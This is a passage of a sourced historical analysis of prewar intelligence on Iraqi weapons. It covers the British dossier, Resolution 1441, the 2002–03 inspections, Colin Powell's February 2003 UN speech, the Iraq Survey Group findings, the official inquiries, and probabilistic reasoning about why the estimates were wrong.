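The paper also left out INR's nuclear dissent. The Carnegie Endowment concluded in 2004 that the intelligence agencies had themselves misrepresented the intelligence.

The official in charge of the paper told the Senate committee that he removed "we" for reasons of style, because he did not know whose name would be on it. This may explain why "we judge" disappeared, but a similar paper in 1998 hardly used "we" and still included words such as "probably" and "apparently". Officials also said they did not name the agencies that dissented about the tubes because Iraq might learn that rockets made a believable cover story. This is a weak excuse, since Iraq had told inspectors about the rockets six years earlier.

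### The British dossier

The British government published its own dossier on 24 September 2002, a week before the Americans finished their estimate. It was more careful in some respects, saying that there was no definitive intelligence linking the tubes to a nuclear programme and that Iraq could not make a nuclear weapon while sanctions remained effective. Without sanctions, Iraq would need at least five years to make its own fissile material. If it obtained the material and other essential parts from abroad, it could have a weapon in one to two years. This one-to-two-year figure depended on much the same condition as the Americans' shortest estimate, but was longer.

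The dossier was much less careful about chemical and biological weapons. In the foreword, Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote that intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Saddam was still producing them, and that Iraq could have some ready within 45 minutes of an order to use them. The 45-minute claim came from a single line of second-hand reporting. Intelligence officials took it to mean short-range battlefield munitions, but the dossier did not explain this. The Sun, a British newspaper, ran the headline "Brits 45 mins from doom" over a story about British bases in Cyprus, which such munitions could not have reached.

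The figure described how fast Iraqi troops could fire weapons that the dossier assumed they had. It was not evidence that those weapons existed, or of how long the government could wait before deciding on war. Lord Butler's official review of British intelligence concluded in July 2004 that the dossier should not have included the claim without stating what it referred to.

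## Resolution 1441 and the demand that Iraq prove its own disarmament

On 8 November 2002, about five weeks after the American estimate, all fifteen members of the UN Security Council voted to give Iraq "a final opportunity" to disarm. *Resolution 1441* (2002) sent weapons inspectors back to Iraq and required Iraq to prove that its weapons were gone.

### What Iraq had to do

The Council found that Iraq was already in "material breach", or serious violation, of the disarmament terms it had accepted in 1991. It gave Iraq 30 days to submit a "currently accurate, full, and complete" declaration of its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes. Iraq also had to give inspectors immediate access to any site, including the presidential palaces, and let them interview anyone in private, inside or outside the country.

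The IAEA handled the nuclear inspections. The newer UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, dealt with chemical and biological weapons and missiles.

The resolution defined a further material breach as false statements or omissions in the declaration and a failure to comply and cooperate. Read literally, a bad declaration was not enough by itself. Iraq delivered a declaration of more than 12,000 pages on 7 December. UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) found little new in it about the banned weapons, and described the biological part as essentially a rearranged version of a 1997 declaration. On 19 December Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, called the omissions another material breach. By then the inspectors had been at work for three weeks, and Iraq was giving them prompt access.

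### Whether the resolution authorised war

The American and British legal case relied on older resolutions. In 1990 the Council had authorised "all necessary means" to get Iraq out of Kuwait and restore peace in the region, and the 1991 ceasefire depended on Iraq's promise to disarm. On this view, a material breach ended the ceasefire and revived the 1990 authorisation, so the Council did not need to vote again. In Resolution 1441, the Council recalled both decisions and reminded Iraq that it faced "serious consequences".

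Opponents replied that "serious consequences" was weaker than "all necessary means", the Council's usual phrase for authorising force. The resolution also told inspectors to report violations to the Council, which would then meet "to consider the situation". According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441*, France and Russia had worried that the original American and British wording set too low a threshold for war and reduced the Council's role. After the vote John Negroponte, the American ambassador, assured members that the text contained no hidden trigger for force, but added that the resolution would not stop a state from acting alone if the Council failed to act.

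Resolution 1441 required the Council to meet again but did not require it to take another decision, so governments with opposite intentions could vote for it. Opponents of the war, who argued that a further decision was needed, seem to have the better argument, because the Council had little reason to reserve the assessment of Iraq's compliance for itself if any member could already go to war.

### Why the burden fell on Iraq

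Iraq's changing declarations about its weapons had given good reason for suspicion. It denied having a biological weapons programme until July 1995, then admitted producing germs but not weapons, and disclosed much more after Hussein Kamel defected that August. Until 1995 it also said it had made only grams of VX, one of the most toxic nerve agents known, but it later declared 3.9 tonnes. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, Iraq declared that it had filled five missile warheads with anthrax and 16 with botulinum toxin, until a senior official said the numbers were the other way round.

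The December 2002 declaration gave more grounds for distrust. Iraq resubmitted an old document but left out a table showing that it had imported about 650 kg of growth medium, the nutrients used to culture bacteria. In his January report to the Council, printed in The Independent, Blix said the omission looked deliberate because Iraq had renumbered the pages. That much medium was enough to produce about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax.

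Iraq was also in the best position to supply evidence, because it knew who had made and destroyed the weapons and could order them to talk. Blix (2003), in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, told members that although it might be hard for Iraq to provide the evidence, "it is not the task of the inspectors to find it". He recalled that South Africa, by cooperating wholeheartedly with inspectors, had convinced the world that it had dismantled its nuclear weapons. Even with that cooperation, the process took two years. The Arms Control Association notes that UN inspectors had found it much harder to account for Iraq's chemical and biological weapons than for its nuclear programme.

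### Anthrax and VX

To account for its anthrax, Iraq had to show how much it had made and what had happened to all of it. It declared 8,445 litres and said that in the summer of 1991, without inspectors present, it had destroyed at its al-Hakam plant whatever was not in weapons. Samples from the al-Hakam dump contained live anthrax, which supported the claim that Iraq had disposed of some there but could not show how much.

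UNSCOM, the earlier inspection body, therefore estimated how much anthrax Iraq could have made. Iraq had the equipment to produce about 22,000 to 39,000 litres, roughly 13,600 to 30,600 litres more than it declared. But the difference depends on how heavily Iraq used that equipment, and some or all of the missing anthrax may never have existed.

UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a working document dated 6 March, used more specific evidence. Inspectors had found traces of anthrax at a vaccine plant where Iraq denied making any. This plant and al-Hakam could together have made 7,000 litres in the first two weeks of 1991, which matched separate information that Iraq had 7,000 litres more than it declared. UNMOVIC also had information that Iraq had moved about 10,000 litres of anthrax away from al-Hakam before the Gulf War. It thought Iraq was unlikely to have brought the anthrax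 back to destroy it just before inspectors arrived. It concluded there was a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres had not been destroyed and might still exist.

American investigators later learned that Iraqi staff had deactivated the missing anthrax with chemicals and dumped it in 1991 near a presidential palace west of Baghdad. According to The Washington Times (2005), the staff were too frightened to tell the regime they had dumped it so close to the palace. UNMOVIC was right to doubt the official story, but the false account did not conceal a stockpile. Iraq's leaders could not have told inspectors the truth if their own scientists were hiding it from them.

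Iraq said that in 1991 it had destroyed its last 1.5 tonnes of VX and nearly all records of its 1990 VX work. As evidence that the records were gone, it supplied handwritten notes of spoken orders to destroy them. UN experts had concluded in 1998 that Iraq could have made 50 to 100 tonnes before the 1991 war, though of uncertain quality. UNMOVIC said that VX made by Iraq's quicker method lasted only one to eight weeks. A slower method could yield VX that might still work in 2003, but UNMOVIC doubted that Iraq had used it to make significant quantities before the 1991 war, so any VX Iraq had kept might have been useless.

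### From "unaccounted for" to "exists"

Blix told the Council on 14 February that an Iraqi document suggested some 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were "unaccounted for". He said that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", but he did not exclude the possibility. Iraq, he said, should either hand over the material or provide credible evidence that it was gone.

Political leaders had already treated estimates of Iraq's past production as stockpiles it still held. In his Cincinnati speech in October 2002, Bush said inspectors thought Iraq had probably produced two to four times the quantity of biological agents it had admitted. He then called this "a massive stockpile of biological weapons that has never been accounted for". But Iraq might have used or destroyed the material, or it might have decayed.

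Missing records may be enough to show that a state has not met its burden of proof, but they are much weaker evidence that it has weapons. A state that destroyed its weapons and records together would have the same gaps in its records as one that kept the weapons. To tell the two apart, analysts needed evidence that was likely only if the weapons had survived, such as filled munitions or a working factory.

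### Sixteen weeks of inspections

Inspectors started work on 27 November 2002 and left on 18 March 2003. According to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*, UNMOVIC made a total of 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which were new to inspectors, and the IAEA made 237 at 148 sites. The inspectors arrived without notice, and UNMOVIC said that Iraq almost always let them in promptly.

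The inspectors' most important find was a missile that Iraq had itself declared, the Al Samoud 2. In February an international panel ruled that it could fly further than the 150 km the Council allowed. Iraq disputed this but began destroying the missiles on 1 March. It had destroyed about 70 by the time the inspectors left, though some 25 missiles and nearly all the engines remained. Inspectors also found 14 empty rocket warheads designed for chemical weapons. They watched Iraqis dig up bombs that Iraq said it had destroyed in 1991, and two of these still held liquid that tested positive for anthrax. The finds showed that Iraq was violating some limits and still had old munitions, but inspectors found no current production of chemical or biological weapons.

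About a dozen countries gave intelligence to UNMOVIC. One tip led inspectors to a private house containing documents, mostly on enriching uranium with lasers. Others led to sites with nothing banned, or only conventional munitions. These repeated failures gave the foreign agencies reason to trust their sources less, unless there was evidence that Iraq had moved the weapons before inspectors arrived. Blix reported no convincing sign that Iraq knew in advance where inspectors were going.

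On 7 March, Blix and Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, reported to the Council on the main suspicions. The table combines their findings from Blix's *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* (2003) and the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*.

| Suspicion | What inspectors checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq wanted aluminium tubes for centrifuges | Rocket designs, purchase records and committee minutes | Centrifuge use unlikely |
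| Iraq bought uranium from Niger | The supposed contract papers, against genuine letters from Niger | Papers not authentic |
| Iraq wanted magnets for centrifuges | Magnets in missiles, electricity meters and field telephones | No declared magnet directly usable |
| Trucks carried germ factories | Mobile workshops and food-testing laboratories | No evidence found |
| Weapons sites lay underground | Buildings, and some locations by ground-penetrating radar | None found |

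The IAEA also explained why the tubes had such tight tolerances, which had puzzled some American analysts. Iraqi engineers had set the original tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets, and several committees had changed them as the project struggled. ElBaradei concluded that three months of intrusive inspections had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons programme. He expected to give the Council a thorough assessment soon.

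Blix was less conclusive. He said Iraq had become much more active since the end of January, but he would not call its cooperation "immediate". UNMOVIC had asked 38 people for private interviews, but only ten had accepted its terms, seven of them in the previous week. Blix estimated that resolving the main remaining issues would take "not years, nor weeks, but months", even if Iraq helped and outside pressure continued.

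Both sides in the Council thought the briefing supported them, and many members had prepared their statements beforehand, according to DW's *U.N. Security Council No Closer to Agreement* (2003). Each side had some evidence for its view, because inspectors had tested many claims about what Iraq was doing in 2003, especially the nuclear ones, but had answered few of the questions about 1991.

A government could therefore expect to learn more by waiting on some questions than on others. With a few more months of inspections, it would probably have learned a great deal about whether Iraq had an active nuclear programme. But those months might have settled very little if Iraq had to prove what it had done with every litre of anthrax, and a government could then treat the inspections as a failure even if inspectors found no weapons.

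### Why March

On the day of the briefing, the United States, Britain and Spain proposed a draft resolution with a deadline of 17 March. Under the draft, Iraq would have failed its final opportunity unless the Council concluded by then that Iraq was cooperating fully. This put an even heavier burden on Iraq, because either the United States or Britain could have vetoed such a conclusion.

The sponsors lacked the votes and abandoned the draft. ElBaradei said the US government advised him late on 16 March to withdraw his inspectors from Baghdad (IAEA 2003). The next evening Bush said that intelligence left "no doubt" that Iraq had lethal weapons, and gave Saddam and his sons 48 hours to leave the country, a demand that Iraq could not have met with any document or interview.

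No known development in Iraq required a decision in March 2003. Iraq had no reactor about to start up, as it had at Osirak in 1981, and American agencies did not expect it to make a bomb from its own material before 2007 to 2009. If Iraq had chemical or biological weapons, it might have used them or given them away while the United States waited until summer or autumn. But the agencies estimated that an invasion would make an attack more likely.

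The American side had more pressing reasons to hurry. By early March more than 240,000 troops were waiting in the Gulf, according to Arab News' *Iraq Disarmament Progresses as US Weighs Its War Options* (2003). Keeping them there was expensive, and sending them home without a result would have weakened the threat. Commanders also preferred to fight before the summer heat, which would be hard on soldiers in chemical protection suits, though the army could have waited until autumn. These pressures came largely from the decision to send so many troops so early.

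Historians disagree about how much the evidence mattered. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides them into two schools. The first holds that the Bush administration mainly wanted to protect the United States from Iraqi weapons and their possible link to terrorists, and the second that it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the second school is right, better inspection results would probably not have stopped the war. The first school has to explain why ElBaradei's findings did not at least delay the war, particularly if, as scholars argue on the blog Duck of Minerva, the main fear was an Iraqi bomb.

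The strongest practical argument against waiting was that inspections depended on the troops. Iraq had kept inspectors out for nearly four years, and Blix and ElBaradei thought outside pressure might explain its new cooperation. According to the United Nations, some Council members insisted that Iraq had made its recent concessions only because an attack was imminent. If the troops had left, Saddam might well have stopped cooperating.

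In August 2002 the Carnegie Endowment proposed "coercive inspections", under which Iraq would have to comply or face the consequences. In January 2003 it recommended stronger inspections instead of an invasion, unless Iraq obstructed them (Carnegie Endowment, 2004). Iraq was yielding to threats, which was a reason to keep threatening it but not necessarily to invade. The United States and its allies never tried to keep up a credible threat for months or years, perhaps with a smaller force, and it is uncertain whether they could have.

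The inspectors had not yet told Iraq exactly which tasks would settle its case. An earlier resolution required them to give the Council a list of key tasks, with clear and precise demands, to protect Iraq from shifting requirements. Iraq had known the main open questions since 1999, so it could not claim ignorance of them. But Blix did not present the draft programme that was to contain the list until 19 March, as he recalled in *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* (2003). The inspectors had left Iraq on 18 March, and the war began on 19 March.

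## Colin Powell's presentation of intelligence to the Security Council in February 2003

On 5 February 2003, six weeks before the invasion of Iraq, US Secretary of State Colin Powell spent about 90 minutes presenting secret intelligence to the UN Security Council. He played recordings of Iraqi officers, showed satellite photographs and repeated what defectors and prisoners had said. According to the White House transcript, *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council* (2003), he assured the council that "every statement I make today is backed up by sources, solid sources". Two days earlier, analysts in his department had called some of those statements highly questionable.

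### Why Washington released the intelligence

In early December 2002 the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, asked the CIA to prepare a response to Iraq's declaration that it had no banned weapons. By late January the response had become a speech to the UN Security Council, whose members were supposed to assess whether Iraq was complying with Resolution 1441.

In the Miller Center's *Interview with Colin L. Powell and Richard L. Armitage* (2020), recorded in 2017, Powell said Bush asked him to "make the case to the world" because he had more credibility than anyone else in the administration. Powell compared the task with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, showed the Council photographs of Soviet missile sites, but he thought an ambassador would not have been enough this time.

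The speech was also aimed at the American public. Bergen, a CNN analyst, cites a Gallup poll taken before the speech in which 63% of Americans trusted Powell on Iraq policy and only 24% trusted Bush. The speech would also give allied governments that faced strong opposition to a war, such as Britain's, evidence to show their own voters.

By Powell's account, Bush had decided in mid-January to take military action, which Congress had authorised the previous October. The speech was therefore meant to win support for a decision already made.

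### The rejected draft and the days at the CIA

A CIA analyst wrote the first version of the presentation. Officials took it to the NSC on 28 December, but the NSC thought it had less detail than the October estimate and sent it back, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. On 24 January the NSC still considered the nuclear case weak and asked for more material.

About a week before the speech, Powell received a different draft, which his staff called a "piece of garbage". He recalled that the CIA would not stand behind any of it. He learned years later that Lewis "Scooter" Libby, Vice President Cheney's chief of staff, had written it after Cheney persuaded Bush that the speech should be like a "legal brief". In court, a one-sided brief does limited harm because the other side's lawyers can read the evidence and answer it, but most members of the Council had never seen the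 reports behind the speech.

Powell discarded the draft and spent four days and nights at the CIA with his staff and George Tenet, the agency's director. They based a new speech on the October 2002 estimate, which reassured Powell because Congress had relied on it. The speech therefore repeated the estimate's mistakes.

Powell required more than one source for every claim, but a CIA analyst and a CIA official involved in the drafting told the Senate committee they had not heard of any ban on single-source claims. The rule also offered little protection when several sources were unreliable. The passage on mobile biological laboratories cited four, including Curveball and a man whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled a fabricator. A defence official who knew about the label attended two of the review meetings but did not recognise the source because the draft did not identify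 him.

The day before the speech, a Defense Department employee working at the CIA objected to these sources by email. The deputy chief of the agency's Iraq task force invited him to talk it over, but said that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said". The deputy chief took no further action, and nobody told Powell about the objections. The deputy chief later said he had thought the agency's specialists already knew about them.

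### The analysts' memos

INR, the State Department's intelligence bureau, reviewed the speech separately. On 31 January its analysts sent Powell a scorecard that rated claims from one star (plausible but not strong) to five stars (a smoking gun) and marked others "weak". They stressed that they were grading analytic merit, "not persuasive power".

In the declassified text, only two passages received five stars. Both were about Iraq's past deceptions and the questions it had left unanswered since the 1990s, rather than evidence of weapons in 2003.

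The Senate committee counted 38 claims that INR considered weak or unsubstantiated. The drafters removed or changed 28 of them and left ten unchanged. The Los Angeles Times' *Flaws Cited in Powell’s U.N. Speech on Iraq* reports that the deletions included a photograph of a man with marks on his arm, offered as evidence of biological experiments on prisoners.

In a second memo on 3 February, INR called the new draft "vastly improved" but listed the seven worst remaining problems. The committee judged that the drafters fixed three. The four that stayed were:

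- the habit of stating what informants had said as fact, with phrases such as "we know that"
- a report that Iraqi agents were driving secret files around in cars
- a report that a missile brigade was hiding warheads filled with biological agents
- a claim that Iraq's aluminium tubes met far stricter tolerances than comparable American rockets, which The Intercept's *Lie After Lie* (2018) sets beside INR's objection to it.

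Powell attributed the missile brigade story to "sources", but the intelligence agencies could show the committee only one report. He also told the Council that he was giving it facts "corroborated by many sources", then said that Iraq had issued a false death certificate for one scientist and put a dozen experts under house arrest. INR had marked both claims weak and called the second highly questionable.

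The review removed a great deal of bad evidence, but the reviewers could only object to problems they knew about. INR did not challenge the claims about mobile laboratories, because nobody had told its analysts about the doubts over Curveball.

### The intercepted conversations

Powell began with a recording of a colonel and a general in the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, talking on 26 November 2002, the day before inspections resumed. In the English version he read out, the colonel worries that inspectors will see a "modified vehicle" from the al-Kindi company, and later says, "We evacuated everything." Powell reminded the Council that al-Kindi had worked on banned weapons.

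INR agreed that the officers were almost certainly hiding a prohibited vehicle, but thought the offence was presumably a breach of the UN's Oil-for-Food programme, which let Iraq sell oil to buy humanitarian goods. The evidence pointed more towards anti-aircraft equipment than long-range missiles. The drafters then cut details associated with the vehicle from the transcript to protect intelligence sources and methods. This made INR uncomfortable, because the shortened text suggested long-range missiles more strongly.

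In the second recording, from 30 January 2003, an officer at headquarters told one in the field that inspectors were looking for "forbidden ammo". In Powell's version, the headquarters officer also ordered him to clean out scrap and abandoned areas, make sure nothing was there, and destroy the message. Powell presented this as an effort to remove evidence of banned weapons. But Iraq had promised the inspectors on 20 January that it would search for more empty chemical warheads like the 12 they had just found, and a genuine search would have needed a similar order. The instruction to destroy the message is harder to explain innocently. It is good evidence that the officer had something to hide from inspectors, but not that he had chemical weapons.

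### The "decontamination" vehicles

Powell showed two photographs of ammunition bunkers at Taji, north of Baghdad. In the first, a truck and a small security building stood beside a bunker. He called them "sure signs" of chemical weapons and identified the truck as a decontamination vehicle, kept there in case of a leak. In the second, taken on 22 December as inspectors arrived, the truck was gone. Powell suggested that someone had tipped Iraq off.

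INR supported much of this passage but had warned that the vehicles were water trucks, which can have legitimate uses. Iraq had given inspectors a possibly plausible explanation for similar activity at another suspected site. It said it had been moving conventional explosives, and a water truck is commonly present during such moves in case of fire.

Powell presented several other satellite images without the qualifications in the original intelligence. The table compares his statements about two more sites with the Senate committee's findings on the intelligence behind them.

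| Site | What Powell told the Council | What the intelligence supported |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Musayyib, a suspected chemical weapons depot | Iraq had shipped chemical weapons through it for at least three years | Possible shipments, in spring 2002 only |
| Al-Musayyib | A human source confirmed the movement seen in the images | One report, about August to November 2002 |
| Al-Musayyib | Iraq scraped away the soil to hide chemical traces | Scraping is a common fire precaution, but could also hide traces |
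| Amiriyah, a vaccine institute | A truck convoy was something "we almost never see" there | Some analysts at the imagery agency thought the traffic was routine |

The photographs were genuine, and Powell admitted that he found such images hard to interpret. His audience depended on the labels and could not have known that analysts disagreed about them.

### The alleged link to al-Qaeda

Powell said there was a "sinister nexus" between Iraq and al-Qaeda, and he built much of this part of his speech around Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, a militant born in Jordan. He said that Zarqawi's network ran a poisons camp in north-eastern Iraq, that Zarqawi had spent two months in Baghdad in 2002 for medical treatment, and that nearly two dozen associates had set up a base in the city.

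Powell acknowledged that the camp was in a Kurdish area outside Saddam's control, but said that Baghdad had an agent among the leaders of the group that ran the area. He also said that a friendly intelligence service had twice asked Iraq about Zarqawi, without result. This was some evidence that Iraq tolerated Zarqawi, but not that it was helping al-Qaeda.

The most serious claim came from Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, a captured al-Qaeda trainer, who said that Iraq had offered two al-Qaeda associates training in chemical or biological weapons. He retracted the claim in January 2004.

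The CIA gave the Senate committee 64 reports supporting the terrorism section. The committee concluded in 2004 that the section did not differ significantly from the agency's earlier assessments. But the CIA had described its June 2002 paper on Iraq and al-Qaeda as "purposefully aggressive" in drawing connections, so Powell could repeat the agency's view faithfully and still give a slanted picture. INR wrote its own memo on the subject, which the CIA never received.

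According to Bergen, it became clear after the invasion that Saddam had not been allied with al-Qaeda. *Colin Powell* (Breslow, 2016) reports that former intelligence officials thought Zarqawi had been a poor recruit for al-Qaeda and that the speech helped raise his status. Within months he was rapidly gaining followers in Iraq and laying the groundwork for what became Islamic State. The invasion probably mattered more to his rise than the publicity did. Powell denied having made him famous and called the subject "almost a passing reference", although he had named Zarqawi 21 times.

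### What publication does to evidence

Someone who releases intelligence to persuade people has to choose what to show, and the choice can mislead even if every item is genuine. Suppose analysts collect 1,000 recordings and photographs from a country with no banned weapons, and 20 look suspicious by chance. A speaker could fill a long presentation with those 20, and the audience could not judge them without knowing about the other 980. Powell told the Council that it would see "an accumulation of facts and disturbing patterns of behavior", but an accumulation is weak evidence when the audience doesn't know what the speaker left out.

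Secrecy then prevents outsiders from checking what remains. Iraq's ambassador complained that he had seven minutes to answer a 90-minute speech, and on 19 February he sent the UN a written rebuttal (Aldouri (2003)). He had no way to question an unnamed informant, although he could dispute what Powell said about Iraq.

The United States let the inspectors test only some of its information privately. The CIA had a list of 148 suspect sites and briefed the inspectors on 67 where it thought it had useful information to add. Tenet told senators on 11 February that the inspectors had been told about every site of high or moderate value. The Senate committee later found this was incorrect.

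Publishing an intelligence judgment also makes it embarrassing to retract. Powell recalled that months after the invasion, when searchers had found no weapons, the CIA still said it stood behind the estimate's judgments. The agency may simply have believed them, but by then the president, Congress and the secretary of state had all publicly relied on its work, so admitting the error would have embarrassed them as well as the agency.

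The prospect of publication improved Powell's speech. INR repeatedly warned that UN inspectors would object to particular claims, which gave him a reason to drop them. The October estimate had not been written for that audience. Publication also allowed inspectors to respond quickly. On 14 February, nine days after the speech, Hans Blix told the Council that Iraq had declared the munitions depot in Powell's photographs and would have expected an inspection there. He said the two pictures were taken several weeks apart and the movement of munitions could just as easily have been routine. By 7 March the IAEA had concluded that the aluminium tubes were probably not for centrifuges. Public scrutiny had exposed weaknesses in the case, but the administration had not made its decision depend on the results.

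### The reception and Powell's later judgment

Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members were represented by their foreign ministers, according to CNN's *Colin Powell Addresses Security Council* (2003). Britain and Spain supported Powell. Britain's foreign secretary said that time was "now very short", and Spain's foreign minister said that Saddam bore full responsibility (U.S. State Department, 2003). But the speech did not persuade enough other members to pass the March draft resolution.

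Powell's speech was better received at home. Dowd recalls in *Pity Colin Powell broke his own rules to enable Iraq invasion* that Mary McGrory, a liberal columnist at The Washington Post, wrote that he had persuaded her and that she had been "as tough as France to convince". The Gallup figures help explain why Bush chose Powell, but they predate the speech, so they don't measure how many people he convinced. Later recollections aren't much help either. Powell said several senators told him they had voted for the war because of his speech, and he had to remind them that they had voted three months before it.

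In May 2004 Powell said that the sourcing had been "inaccurate and wrong, and in some cases deliberately misleading", and that he regretted it. By 2016 he was calling the speech "a great intelligence failure" and describing himself as "a salesman that day". He expected the speech to be the first item in his obituary.

Powell was right to blame the intelligence agencies for the claim about mobile laboratories, since people at the CIA knew of serious doubts and did not tell him. The Senate committee also found that much of what the CIA supplied or cleared for the speech was overstated, misleading or incorrect. He has less excuse for the claims about the missile brigade, the files in cars and the tubes, which he presented even though his own analysts had objected to all three in writing.

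## What was found in Iraq after the invasion and why the estimates were wrong

American troops began looking for banned weapons during the invasion. In June 2003 the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team with British members, took over the search. David Kay, its first leader, told the US Senate in January 2004 that Iraq had already destroyed its weapons. His successor, Charles Duelfer, completed the group's main report that September and said he too had expected to find more.

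### What the Iraq Survey Group found

Kerr (2004), in *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*, summarises the findings. The table sets them against the American estimate of October 2002.

| Subject | Estimate | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq was rebuilding its programme | No concerted effort to restart it after 1991 |
| Chemical | New production, probably 100 to 500 tonnes in stock | Stockpile destroyed in 1991, no credible sign of new production |
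| Biological | Active programme with mobile factories | Weapons apparently destroyed in 1991 and 1992, research programme abandoned in 1996, no mobile factories |
| Missiles | Some could fly beyond the UN limit of 150 km | Correct: one type in production, three more in development |
| Scud missiles | Up to a few dozen hidden since 1991 | No evidence of any |
| Unmanned aircraft | Probably meant to spread germs | Some exceeded the UN range limit, but not for this purpose |

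The agencies were right about the missiles' range, which was the easiest judgment to check because Iraq had declared the main missile and inspectors had examined it. They wrongly inferred from gaps in Iraq's records that it was hiding missiles.

The chemical volume of the Iraq Survey Group's *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004), known as the Duelfer report, mentions a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions. The New York Times reported in 2014 that American troops had found about 5,000 chemical warheads, shells and bombs between 2004 and 2011, and that some had injured the soldiers who handled them. Iraq had made all of them before 1991, so they did not come from the renewed production that the agencies had described.

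Iraq could have resumed making chemical weapons. The Iraq Survey Group judged that in 2003 the country could probably have made large quantities of mustard agent within three to six months. Nerve agent would have taken up to two years and required imported chemicals, which Iraq had apparently not tried to buy in bulk. Iraq's intelligence service also ran secret laboratories that tested poisons on people, but the group found no evidence that the laboratories were producing chemical or biological weapons.

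The group concluded that Saddam Hussein meant to resume chemical weapons work once sanctions ended. Former officials' accounts and Saddam's remarks in captivity gave this conclusion some support, but it is weaker than the physical findings because the investigators found no explicit order. In his introduction to the report, Duelfer argued that Saddam ruled through hints, so the lack of written orders was "not meaningful one way or the other". That may be right, but then a search of the files could not have disproved the claim.

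After the report appeared, Bush and Blair defended the war by pointing to Saddam's intentions. The Iraq Inquiry noted that Blair had not given this explanation before the war. Saddam's intentions were also a poor argument for invading in March 2003. Duelfer thought that support for sanctions could not have lasted indefinitely, but nobody on the Security Council was seriously discussing lifting them at the time. Kay told Kerr's magazine that UN monitoring would have detected any large-scale restart of weapons programs, though perhaps not small-scale cheating with chemical or biological weapons.

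### Four official inquiries

Four inquiries examined the failure and agreed on much of it. Their findings differed partly because their governments had allowed them to ask different questions.

| Inquiry | Main diagnosis | Political pressure |
|---|---|---|
| US Senate committee, July 2004 | The underlying reports did not support most of the main judgments, and "groupthink" kept analysts from noticing | No evidence that officials coerced analysts |
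| Butler review, July 2004 | MI6 had not checked its sources well enough, and the dossier lost warnings about thin intelligence | No deliberate distortion |
| Silberman-Robb commission, March 2005 | Poor collection, untested assumptions and bad sources | No judgment changed because of pressure |
| Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry, July 2016 | An "ingrained belief" that nobody tested | No improper influence on the dossier's text, but Blair's foreword went beyond the intelligence |

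The early inquiries cleared politicians of corrupting the intelligence analysis but did not judge how they had used it. President Bush's order creating the Silberman-Robb commission did not authorise it to investigate that question, and the Senate committee left it to a second report. That report, published in June 2008, found that the intelligence did not support officials' claims of a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda.

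### Few sources and an old assumption

The United States had no embassy in Baghdad, and after December 1998 there were no inspectors either. In *Case Study*, the Silberman-Robb commission found that the agencies had collected "precious little" about Iraq's weapons in the years before the war. In the October estimate, the agencies admitted that they knew less about the nuclear programme than they had before the Gulf War, but only on page 13, after stating twice that Iraq was rebuilding the programme.

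A few more spies might not have improved the estimates, because only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to destroy weapons and stop work. *Cheaters Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2023), a lecture based partly on Iraqi officials' private archives, reports that some senior officials did not believe Saddam when he told them there were no weapons. A well-placed informant could therefore have sincerely reported that Iraq was armed.

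Analysts knew so little because they lacked sources, but much of their confidence came from the shock of learning in 1991 how much Iraq had hidden. In November 1990 they had expected no Iraqi bomb until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a coordinated programme. After the Gulf War, they were reluctant to let a lack of evidence reassure them again. In October 1997 they still thought Iraq would need five to seven years to make fissile material, but could not say whether those years had already begun.

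The Silberman-Robb commission considered it reasonable for analysts to suspect that Iraq still had weapons. But the suspicion then "hardened into a presumption", and analysts began to require evidence that Iraq did not have them. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes the government's agreed assessments, did much the same. Neither the committee nor the policymakers examined the possibility that Iraq had no weapons or programmes.

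### Why empty searches changed so few minds

The effect of this assumption can be calculated. Let *p* be the probability an analyst gives to hidden weapons before a search, and *m* the chance that inspectors would miss them if they existed. After a search that finds nothing, the probability should be:

*pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*)

Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that Iraq has banned weapons and thinks it hides them so well that a search would miss them 95% of the time. After one empty search, the probability that Iraq has them falls only to 89.5%.

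Fifty empty searches should count for much more than one if each is a separate chance to find weapons. The chance of missing real weapons every time is then 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, and the probability of hidden weapons falls to 41%. But if Iraq has advance warning of every visit, all fifty searches fail for the same reason, and the analyst learns little more from them than from one. It therefore mattered that Hans Blix, in February 2003, had seen no convincing sign of such warnings.

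Some analysts made a worse mistake and counted Iraq's denials as further evidence of deceit. A disarmed Iraq would also have denied having weapons, so the denials should have barely changed the estimated probability that it had them. A search that finds nothing should never raise that probability, since searchers are certain to find nothing if there are no weapons. The Iraq Inquiry thought Britain should have formally reassessed its judgments after Blix's February report, or at the latest after his 7 March report.

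### Judgments built on other judgments

The Silberman-Robb commission used the word "layering" for analysis that builds one uncertain judgment on another without carrying the doubts forward. The estimate of Iraq's chemical stockpile is an example. Analysts inferred from gaps in Iraq's accounts that it had kept old weapons. They also judged that lorry traffic at ammunition depots in spring 2002 involved chemical weapons, and inferred from the amount of traffic that Iraq had recently made more. The US imagery agency later concluded that the traffic had nothing to do with chemical weapons.

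Suppose each of three such steps is 80% likely to be right if the earlier ones are. The chance that all three are right is 0.8³, or 51%. A reader who sees only the last step, described as probable, will think the conclusion is much more likely to be right than it is.

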